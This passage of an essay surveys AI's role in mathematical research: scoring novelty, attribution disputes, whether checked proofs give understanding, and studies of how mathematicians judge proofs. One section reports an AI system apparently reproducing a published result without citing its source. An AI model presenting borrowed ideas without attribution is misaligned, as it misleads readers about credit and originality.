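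Somani has also tried to use Mathlib to measure the novelty of methods. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) describes a program that finds the 32 earlier theorems whose statements are most similar to a new theorem's. It uses their proofs and broader statistics about the library to predict which families of earlier results the new proof will rely on. It then checks which families the proof term actually uses. Each of these adds −log q to the score, multiplied by a weight, where q is the probability the program had assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms and a weight of 1, a family with probability ½ adds 1 point and a family with probability 1/1024 adds 10.

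Somani asked topologists which of two proofs took the less standard route. On 76 pairs, the score agreed with the majority of three experts 53 times, or 70 percent, where guessing would give about half. The best language-model judge agreed with them 60 times, but the sample was too small to establish that it was better. Somani says the score does not measure importance or originality. It also ignores new definitions and unexpected connections between familiar tools, so it would tend to miss an advance that combines two known methods. A needless detour through an unrelated field could raise the score.

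*Proof Perplexity* (2026) instead proposes scoring each step by how hard it is to reconstruct. It argues that comparison with old versions of the library does not show how easily an automated search could rediscover a step. Neither approach can detect that a method is standard in unformalized papers.

### When a source is missing

An idea also looks new when the person or system using it doesn't cite its source. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces something it learned in training without attributing it. They searched the log of Aletheia's reasoning on Problem 1089 and found that Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper containing the answer but mentioned that paper's sequel many times. They consider this a very likely case of such plagiarism, but they cannot be sure, because a log doesn't show everything a system learned in training.

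For Problem 1089, this doesn't affect whether the result is new, since Bannai and Bannai had it first either way. It matters more when the theorem is new but the idea behind it comes from someone else, because readers may then credit the AI system with a method it copied.

Mathematicians responded to this concern, among others, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group published on June 2, 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It describes specific authors taking credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness as a basic value of mathematics, and warns that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. Under the declaration, human authors therefore remain solely responsible for complete and accurate citations and should actively look for the sources that made a result possible. If they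 cannot attribute the result satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* counted 37 verified signatories on the first day, and the number has since passed 2,600.

The advice to admit failure is sensible, because otherwise readers may take a missing citation as a claim to originality. But authors who did not train the model cannot trace its ideas back through the training data. They can only search the literature, which the Erdős problems have shown to be difficult.

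### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 a public dispute arose over attribution of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. On September 8 OpenAI released a 166-page proof, with Lean code, that under these equations a fluid starting at rest and driven by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in finite time. Gamburd (2026) recounts in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that twelve hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of the Courant Institute had publicly described a year's work on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic.

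According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

The two teams announced different theorems. According to *From Solvers to Research*, Buckmaster's announcement concerned the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and the dates of the announcements do not settle who deserves credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, described the problem as "apparently" settled and said it would take its time evaluating the work and assigning credit.

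Gamburd traces the approach further back, to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who spent several years building solutions of this kind by hand for an ideal fluid. In his account, Alpöge and Buckmaster extended their program considerably with AI assistance, and OpenAI's model also assembled its strategy from a human program. Gamburd is a fierce critic of the AI companies, but other specialists can check this part of his account by comparing the constructions. If he is right, OpenAI's method was not entirely new even if the company's denial is true, because its model could have learned the basic approach from published papers. Finding out whether anyone at OpenAI knew of the unpublished work requires records of what people and models had access to, because comparing the proofs cannot show this.

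An earlier proof of OpenAI's theorem would show that OpenAI's was not the first, and a reader would only have to check that the two statements match. An earlier paper with a similar method would not settle whether OpenAI's method was new, because a method can clearly build on earlier work and still contain an important new idea. Specialists would have to judge how much the model had added.

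## What is mathematical understanding, and does a checked proof provide it?

A person can confirm every step of a proof without understanding it, but specialists have to understand a proof to judge how much it adds to earlier work. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real product is human understanding. He gave the example of Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, which involved far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mainly because it did not help people understand why four colors are enough, and that doubts about its correctness played little part.

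Thurston pointed out that people can understand a single concept in many ways. They can think of a derivative as the slope of a graph, the speed of a moving object, what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope, or a formally defined limit. Someone who knows only the formal limit can check, line by line, that a smooth function has derivative 0 at the top of a hill, but someone who pictures the slope expects this before seeing a proof, because the ground there is level.

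He also described his work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years of his proving a series of strong theorems, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because they expected him to leave nothing to prove. Thurston did not think he had exhausted the subject. His papers contained proofs, but other people needed his way of thinking and could not easily get it from the papers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others joined in. This is one mathematician's account of his own career, but it shows how correct proofs could do some harm to a field.

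### Two proofs of the same theorem

In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) tries to state precisely what Thurston meant. He compares two proofs that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7².

The first proof is an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out both sides:

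(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

A proof assistant can confirm this identity almost instantly. But nothing in it shows where ac − bd came from, and Avigad thinks it leaves the theorem mysterious.

The second proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is

(a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Since −i is also a square root of −1, replacing i with −i throughout a correct calculation gives another correct calculation. It follows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which proves the theorem. In the example, 5 is the norm of 2 + i and 13 is the norm of 3 + 2i, so 65 is the norm of their product, 4 + 7i.

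The second proof also explains why 65 is a sum of two squares in another way, 8² + 1², which the theorem does not mention. The number 13 is also the norm of 3 − 2i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. The same reasoning works for the numbers a + b√−5 from the discussion of primes. Their norms are a² + 5b², so the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 6 = 1² + 5 · 1² and 9 = 2² + 5 · 1², and their product is 54 = 7² + 5 · 1².

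Avigad concludes that mathematical understanding consists of abilities. People who understand a proof can justify each step, and they can also see how someone might have found it and find similar proofs. People who understand the concept of a group can state the definition, recognize examples and apply the standard theorems. This account matches how teachers describe what a student understands, and it makes understanding testable.

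The account also explains why inspecting a proof cannot settle how much understanding it provides. The abilities belong to the reader, so the same proof can provide understanding to one person and not to another. An experienced algebraist might see where to insert a 5 in the first identity and get the result about a² + 5b² without using Gaussian integers. A beginner might learn nothing from either proof.

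Avigad applies his account of understanding to individuals, research communities and neural networks, whereas Thurston wrote about human understanding. This difference hardly mattered when people found all the proofs.

### A proof that its author had not mastered

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's Claude, that prove the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions. The only accompanying text was a four-page note that did not contain the proof. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument, and that he thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. A version in ordinary mathematical language had passed 250,000 pages.

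The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day and added that they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. They thus distinguished certifying the proof from understanding it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, illustrates the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. On November 21, an independent kernel finished checking all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. A day later, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft derived the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses, none of which it fully proved.

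The formal proof soon shrank. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new version in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The longer edition is the more readable one, so length is a poor guide to how easy a formal proof is to follow.

Meanwhile, three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. But a complete written proof appeared by the end of the month. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) is about 700 pages long and relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. Its argument follows Sernau's readable edition, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with drafting, reasoning and checking.

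### Why one half?

The outline of the argument is much easier to follow than its details. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps.

Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The guide plots the function

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) · (y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

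where the sum runs over whole numbers n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. The sum depends on where the primes are, and the other terms remove its predictable part. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046 · √y of log 2π, which is about 1.838. For y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute to the sum, which comes to 9.114. This makes G(10) about 1.861. The difference from log 2π is 0.023, and the hypothesis allows 0.146.

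Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G whose height grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. A zero with real part above ½ would therefore add a wave that outgrows √y, pushing G both far above and far below its normal range. Showing that G never rises much above √y is thus enough to rule out such zeros, and no bound is needed on how far G falls. This is one of the well-understood steps. The other is that the zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line where the real part is ½, so if none lie to the right of it, none lie to the left.

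The hard part is to prove the upper limit for suitable combinations of such sums. Liu does this by estimating the size of a single determinant from above and from below. The determinant comes from a chain of m theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one space into a highly symmetric function on another. Let R stand for the error in the prime sum. After taking logarithms, dividing by the dimension of the space and ignoring a tiny correction, the upper bound is A − mR + L and the lower bound is A − 3L − 2I. Here A is a large main term, and L and I are smaller errors. The lower bound cannot exceed the upper one, so

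A − 3L − 2I ≤ A − mR + L

The main term cancels, which leaves mR ≤ 4L + 2I, or R ≤ (4L + 2I)/m.

A longer chain therefore gives a stronger limit on the primes. To control the primes up to x, Liu uses a chain of about √x lifts. In Liu's scaling, L and I grow very slowly, so R is at most slightly more than 1/√x. This matches the Riemann hypothesis, which requires a limit of about √x on G, or about 1/√x after dividing by x. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain.

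This sketch explains where the ½ comes from, which a reader could hardly learn from the fact that the kernel accepted the proof. It does not explain why the upper bound contains −mR, which takes Liu hundreds of pages. Some details may look arbitrary even to people who have checked them. For instance, Liu works throughout with multiples of 18,480, and a reader can confirm that this number works without seeing whether a smaller one would. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people feel they have not understood a proof while its steps seem "engendered by caprice".

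On November 29 Liu and the company Axiom separately released proofs of the hypothesis for zeta functions of many further number systems. The proofs use the same determinant strategy but reach the result in different ways. By Avigad's standard, extending a method like this is strong evidence of understanding, and these extensions came only nine days after Alpöge's release. It is less clear how much of that understanding any one person has, since AI systems had such a large part in the work.

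### Is correctness enough, and is it necessary?

In February 2026, nine months before Alpöge's release, Weatherall and Wolfson argued that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal proof system, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles proofs play in mathematical practice. They argue against what philosophers call the Standard View, which holds that an ordinary proof serves its purpose because a formal proof corresponds to it. Avigad is a leading defender of this view.

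Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness is not sufficient, for two reasons. A correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, such as another fact about the constant functions in the rumored thesis. It may also fail to help anyone understand the subject. They hold that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that this last claim is too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. On November 21 mathematicians learned that the test never makes a mistake, although nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis held. Weatherall and Wolfson concede in passing that merely knowing a theorem is true can be valuable because it helps to prove other things. They could reply that this value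 belongs to the theorem, not the proof, but nobody knew the theorem was true until a kernel accepted the proof. A correct proof of an important statement therefore has some epistemic value even if nobody understands it, though mathematicians gain much more from it once somebody does.

In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent most of their methods while looking for proofs. Alpöge's release was a little like getting the oracle's answer to one question, but it also included a proof that people could study. So far, they have explained, shortened and extended that proof, which Rav would not have predicted from an oracle that gives only answers.

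Weatherall and Wolfson offer three arguments that correctness is not necessary. One is that no single formal system is enough. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Gerhard Gentzen had to go beyond ordinary arithmetic to prove that arithmetic is consistent, and his proof is still valuable. This is right, but it leaves open whether every good proof can be formalized in some system. Weatherall and Wolfson expect that it can, because logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. They think logicians would look for a new system if mathematicians accepted a proof that fit no existing one. They compare this to the slight difference between Mercury's orbit and Newton's predictions, which revealed a fault in the theory.

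Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalizing the disputed proof. This was mostly true when they wrote it, but there were exceptions, such as Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. According to Fukui, the referees reported being only 99 percent certain of the proof, and Hales's project completed a formal version in 2014. Weatherall and Wolfson also wrote that mathematicians do not certify new techniques by formalizing them.

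Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that mistakes can be fruitful. In the papers that founded algebraic topology, Poincaré claimed that any closed three-dimensional space that passes a certain algebraic test is a three-dimensional sphere. He later found a space that passes the test but is not a sphere, which one can build by gluing together the opposite faces of a dodecahedron. He then asked whether a stronger test would be enough. This question became the Poincaré conjecture, which guided topologists for about a century before Grigori Perelman proved it. Weatherall and Wolfson infer that the value lies in the whole process of proposing, criticizing and repairing arguments, not in the finished text.

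Poincaré's mistake helped topology because he discovered it. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to justify their beliefs, and that an argument with a serious error is not really a proof. So the example shows that a failed proof can be valuable, but not that a successful proof can be incorrect.

### Learning by formalizing

Formalizing a proof can also teach people why it works. In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to verify a central theorem of condensed mathematics, a new framework he had helped create for combining algebra with topology. He was not completely sure of the theorem. Volunteers finished the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022.

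The project removed Scholze's doubts and also helped him understand his argument. He wrote in June 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument worked. While the volunteers were formalizing some facts about convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, he realized that the key step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers. Johan Commelin, who led the volunteers, found that a simpler construction could replace one of the most intricate parts of the proof.

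Avigad's discussion of modularity suggests why this happens. People can hold only a few facts in mind at once, so they break a long argument into parts that they can use without remembering how each one works. Authors can leave the boundaries between parts vague in an ordinary proof, but in a proof assistant they must state exactly what each part assumes and proves.

Fukui found a vague boundary of this kind when he formalized his proof about magic squares. His manuscript showed that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, then treated them as if their values could never be square numbers. The second claim does not follow from the first, because 2t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 9 when t is 2.

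In both cases people learned by working through the statements, and Lean's final check added certainty but not insight. If an AI system does all of that work, nobody has to learn anything. A formal proof can still help people afterwards. As Fukui notes, anyone who wants to understand Alpöge's proof can start from a theorem they know to be true and ask why a particular device works, without worrying that the next page contains a fatal error.

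### Are proofs only a proxy?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao and Scholze. They wrote it in September, after AI systems had begun to solve major open problems. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who helped write the Leiden Declaration, likewise describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

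According to the medallists, solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. Advisers also gave students problems to develop their skills, not only to get the answers. The medallists fear that mass-producing solutions could "destroy fertile ground", and they complain that companies announce results before anyone has had time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

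Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and taking the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences of those are 12, 18, 24, and the next differences are 6 and 6. He discovered that for nth powers this process always ends in copies of n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He did not prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he later met them in class.

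Gowers objects to the idea that understanding is the goal and solving problems merely the means. *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay he wrote about 25 years earlier, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have people all along this spectrum, and he does not want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He mentions that Jacob Tsimerman, another medallist who did not sign, has a very similar attitude, and that a September post by Daniel Litt overlaps significantly with his own.

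The medallists make one claim about evidence and another about values, and Gowers disputes only the claim about values. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports their claim about evidence. For most of history, anyone who announced such a proof would have understood it better than anyone else, but Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around his. On values, Gowers's description of his colleagues seems more accurate, but it gives them little reason to be cheerful, because anyone else who wanted to be the one to prove the Riemann hypothesis has lost the chance, even though those who wanted to understand the zeros of the zeta function now have a great deal to study.

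### Credit for explanations

If proofs no longer show that somebody understands, mathematicians may want to reward something else. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos of 3Blue1Brown, has a candidate. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer the question of how anyone would think of an idea. He distinguishes them from proofs in several ways:

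- *Definitions.* A proof usually begins with them. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after readers have seen the problem that it solves.
- *Mistakes.* Every claim in a proof must be correct. A motivated explanation may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and then repair it.
- *Scope.* A proof shows that a theorem is true. A motivated explanation should also make clear why the theorem was worth asking about and how people use it.

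Even Avigad's second proof about sums of squares falls a little short of this, because the Gaussian integers appear for no stated reason. A motivated explanation could begin with the fact that a² − b² factors as (a + b)(a − b), and ask whether a² + b² factors too. It generally does not with ordinary numbers, because the signs come out wrong. A number i whose square is −1 would fix the signs, giving a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi). The product (a² + b²)(c² + d²) then has four factors, and grouping a + bi with c + di, and a − bi with c − di, produces another sum of two squares. The mathematics is the same as before, but the reader can see why someone might have invented the Gaussian integers.

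Sanderson admits that he could seem to be promoting his own kind of work, although his career does not depend on academic credit. A motivated explanation can still require years of training to follow, so he does not mean popularization. One of his examples is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce their fields. Gowers, who edited it, estimated that it took half his working time for about five years, and said winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such projects. Sanderson thinks it is a shame that anyone should need a Fields Medal for that. Fukui makes a similar complaint about Alpöge's proof, arguing that explaining it is now the most important task but that the credit system barely rewards people for explaining someone else's theorem.

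Sanderson writes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations" because an explanation is not simply valid or invalid. As a practical test, he suggests going through an explanation and asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. He thinks readers can apply this test fairly consistently, though not as rigidly as a kernel checks a proof.

A weakness of the test is that an explanation can feel complete and still be wrong. Cauchy's argument about polyhedra makes readers feel they could have found it themselves, but it fails for the picture frame. A formal proof protects against this kind of mistake, so motivated explanations work best alongside proofs. Avigad's account suggests a harder test of the explanation itself, which is whether its readers can go on to prove something it did not cover.

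## How far do mathematicians agree in these judgments?

Mathematicians sometimes disagree even about correctness, the one judgment a proof assistant can take over. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they had a particular gap in mind, while the others had only failed to find one.

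Much of this disagreement may concern unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62 percent accepted an argument that relied on a computer and 39 percent one that relied on a picture, but agreement on the other three was above 98 percent. The participants also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the two unusual arguments.

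Formalization would settle most such disputes. Formalizing the calculus argument would require justifying any step that readers doubted, and formalizing the picture would require putting its reasoning into words. Mathematicians have no such procedure for settling disputes about quality or importance.

### How mathematicians describe proofs

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, drew up eighty adjectives, starting from Tao's list of things that "good mathematics" can mean. They asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate how accurately each adjective described it. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. Psychologists arrived at the "Big Five" personality traits in the same way. The analysis gave four dimensions:

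| Dimension | Words that fit it best |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics | striking, ingenious, inspired, profound |
| Intricacy | dense, difficult, intricate, not simple |
| Utility | practical, informative, efficient, applicable |
| Precision | precise, careful, meticulous, rigorous |

A fifth group contained words such as "crude" and "careless", which hardly anyone applied to their proof. The five groups together accounted for only 45 percent of the variation in the answers.

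The four dimensions were nearly independent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the correlation in this survey was only 0.15 between "elegant" and "simple" and 0.08 between "beautiful" and "simple", although the mathematician Michael Atiyah once said that elegance is more or less the same as simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people link beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one.

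The words "deep", "innovative" and "enlightening" all belong to the aesthetic dimension, although they seem to describe significance, novelty and understanding. Proofs may often have all three qualities together, as one would expect from Tao's essay, or people who like a proof may rate it highly on everything. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot show whether mathematicians agree, because each participant chose a different proof.

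### One proof, 112 opinions

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) had 112 mathematicians rate the same proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem: if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

The proof uses every pair made up of a line through at least two of the points and one of the points not on that line. Among these pairs, choose a line ℓ and a point P with the smallest distance between them, and let Q be the place on ℓ nearest to P. Suppose ℓ contained three of the points. Then two of them, A and B, would lie on the same side of Q, with A closer to Q than B is, and possibly at Q itself. But A would be closer to the line through P and B than P is to ℓ, which contradicts the choice of ℓ and P. So ℓ contains exactly two of the points.

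The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection inspired by Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. Its authors, Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler, call this proof "simply the best". Inglis and Aberdein therefore expected most participants to rate it fairly highly for aesthetics. On a scale from 4 to 20, however, 60 percent gave it an aesthetic score below the midpoint and only 32 percent scored it above. Opinions also varied widely on the other three dimensions, including precision. The participants fell into three groups:

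- 51 people found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and not intricate.
- 25 found it useful, but neither beautiful, precise nor intricate.
- 36 gave it low scores on everything, especially aesthetics.

Neither career stage nor whether participants worked in pure or applied mathematics had a significant effect. This is only weak evidence that a mathematician's field doesn't matter, since 83 percent of the participants were pure mathematicians and the analysis did not compare, say, geometers with algebraists. Inglis and Aberdein also caution that the results for one proof may not hold for others.

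### Ratings and rankings

A survey with only one proof also cannot distinguish strict raters from people with different tastes. Suppose one mathematician gives three proofs 18, 14 and 10 points for beauty, and another gives them 12, 8 and 4. They rank the proofs identically, but their scores for the second proof fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. Strictness could explain why 36 people gave low scores on everything, though it does not explain why 25 thought the proof useful but not beautiful.

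Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?* by using comparative judgment, in which people choose between two items at a time and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates agreed about beauty both within and across groups. Sa concludes in a doctoral thesis that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree in their aesthetic judgments but seem to disagree about what makes something beautiful. Asking people for their criteria could therefore make their judgments seem to differ more than they do.

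An older poll shows how an average can hide disagreement. In 1990 David Wells reported how 68 mathematicians had rated 24 theorems for beauty. As Inglis and Aberdein recount, the favorites were the equation e^(iπ) = −1, Euler's formula for polyhedra and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The lowest rating went to an identity about p(n), the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. For example, p(4) is 5, because the possible sums are 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The identity shows that p(4), p(9), p(14) and so on are multiples of 5. Yet Hardy had said he would choose this identity from all of Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas.

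### Does agreement come from training?

Mathematicians might agree because their education taught them to admire the same things, and one way to test this is to ask people without that education. In 2019 Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger gave laypeople four short arguments, including one that consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. According to The Psychologist, the participants rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings, such as John Constable's *The Hay Wain*, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings tended to agree. Yale University's *Study looks at how people gauge the beauty of math* reports that people also agreed more than chance would predict when rating the arguments on nine criteria, including elegance, intricacy and universality.

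Inglis told Scientific American that he found the results very persuasive but counterintuitive, because his own work had led him to expect aesthetic judgments in mathematics to be unstable. Laypeople are very unlikely to have learned their preferences through mathematical training. But agreement can be better than chance and still be slight, and these arguments were chosen to be easy to follow. Laypeople cannot judge whether a research paper is deep, because they do not know what was already possible.

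Some agreement among professional mathematicians comes from other people's opinions. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report an experiment in which mathematicians' aesthetic judgments of proofs tended to conform to those of others. Ten mathematicians who praise a theorem after hearing a famous colleague praise it therefore provide less evidence than ten who reached the same opinion independently.

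The philosopher and mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought that mathematicians who call a proof beautiful really mean that it is enlightening. The correlation of 0.57 between "beautiful" and "enlightening" in the survey of 255 mathematicians seems to support him. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, asked undergraduates to rate a proof's beauty and measured their understanding of it in three ways. Students who said they understood the proof better tended to find it more beautiful, but beauty ratings were almost unrelated to the two measures that tested what students could do. If the same is true of professionals, calling a proof "enlightening" may reflect a reader's feeling of understanding more than their ability to use its ideas.

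### Judging importance at top journals

A journal's opinion of a paper's importance can decide a mathematician's career. For *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 mathematicians who had worked as journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers. They told him that in the early 2000s, as submissions grew, top journals began to split refereeing into two stages. An editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the results would be important enough if they were correct. Someone else, often a younger mathematician, then spends days or weeks checking the proof, but only if that opinion is favorable.

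One editor expected experts to spend one to five minutes on a quick opinion. Editors estimated that a paper that passes this stage has an 80 to 90 percent chance of acceptance at some journals, but less than a 50 percent chance at others. Greiffenhagen could not obtain statistics on this. Another editor said that most rejections happen because the paper is not interesting enough, not because it contains mistakes.

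"Very good" can mean different things to different people, so experts often name journals instead. They might write that a paper is a little below the level of one journal but would suit another. Editors told Greiffenhagen that mathematicians largely share a ranking of journals, and one called it "quite well synchronised". This is the editors' belief, and mathematicians who agree on the ranking could still disagree about where a particular paper belongs. Greiffenhagen collected 120 quick opinions but did not measure how often two experts agree about the same paper.

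Several practices Greiffenhagen describes would make agreement look stronger than it is. Experts know who wrote the paper, and many have already heard the author present it. An editor who works for two journals may reject a paper at one and accept it at the other using the same reports, so the second decision is not a separate opinion. One interviewee complained that a certain group of mathematicians usually controls the top journals, and that papers solving problems the group proposed get in more easily. Hardly anyone else criticized the ranking of journals, but Greiffenhagen acknowledges that he mostly interviewed senior people who had done well under it. Of the 111 journals his interviewees discussed, 70 were in the top quarter of a standard ranking.

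### Do referees agree with each other?

Fukui recounts that when the Royal Society began commissioning written referee reports in the 1830s, its first two referees disagreed. Mathematics journals typically ask a single referee for a full report, so they provide little evidence of how often referees agree. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, instead studied conferences, where several people review each paper. They compared data from one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science, where researchers also prove theorems, with published data from other sciences.

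They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (F − E) / (1 − E)

Here F is the proportion of papers on which two referees agree, and E is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If each referee accepts half the papers, E is 0.5. If they agree on three quarters of the papers, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Geist and colleagues used a version that counts a difference between "borderline" and a definite verdict as half a disagreement.

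| Source of the reviews | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Mathematics conference | 0.78 |
| Seven theoretical computer science conferences | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Two neuroscience journals | 0.09 and 0.29 |
| Two information science conferences | −0.04 and 0.19 |

A referee's recommendation depends on whether a paper is new and interesting as well as whether it is correct, so mathematicians may not agree more just because proofs are either right or wrong. Suppose that 20 percent of submissions contain a fatal error that every referee finds, and that each referee accepts or rejects the remaining 80 percent at random. Two referees then agree on the flawed papers and on half of the others, which is 60 percent of submissions. Each accepts 40 percent of papers and rejects 60 percent, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa is only 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17. Fukui notes that Löwe has since shown that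 one cannot tell from measures of this kind whether referees reliably judge correctness.

The figure of 0.78 therefore suggests that referees at the mathematics conference also agreed about much besides correctness, unless most of the rejected papers were wrong. But it comes from 76 papers at one conference, whose referees may have had similar training and interests.

Some disagreement between referees may be about what their job is. Geist and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 13 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the editors rated the importance of judging novelty at 4.7, correctness at 4.5, interest at 4.3 and the quality of the writing at 3.5. Six thought a referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought it was enough to check some. Two referees who follow different policies could reach different verdicts on a paper even if they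 have the same standards for good mathematics.

Having referees score each quality separately would be more informative. A study of physics reviewers, *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality*, did this and found only moderate agreement, even in what it describes as a nearly ideal case. There seems to be no similar study of mathematicians.

### Novelty, fidelity and definitions

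The journal editors rated novelty highest, but these studies do not show how well mathematicians agree about it. The count of new results among Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems fell because of new information, not different standards, so the drop is not good evidence about agreement. Mathematicians probably disagree more often about the novelty of a method than about the novelty of a result, since two people can know the same earlier papers and still differ on how much a proof adds to them.

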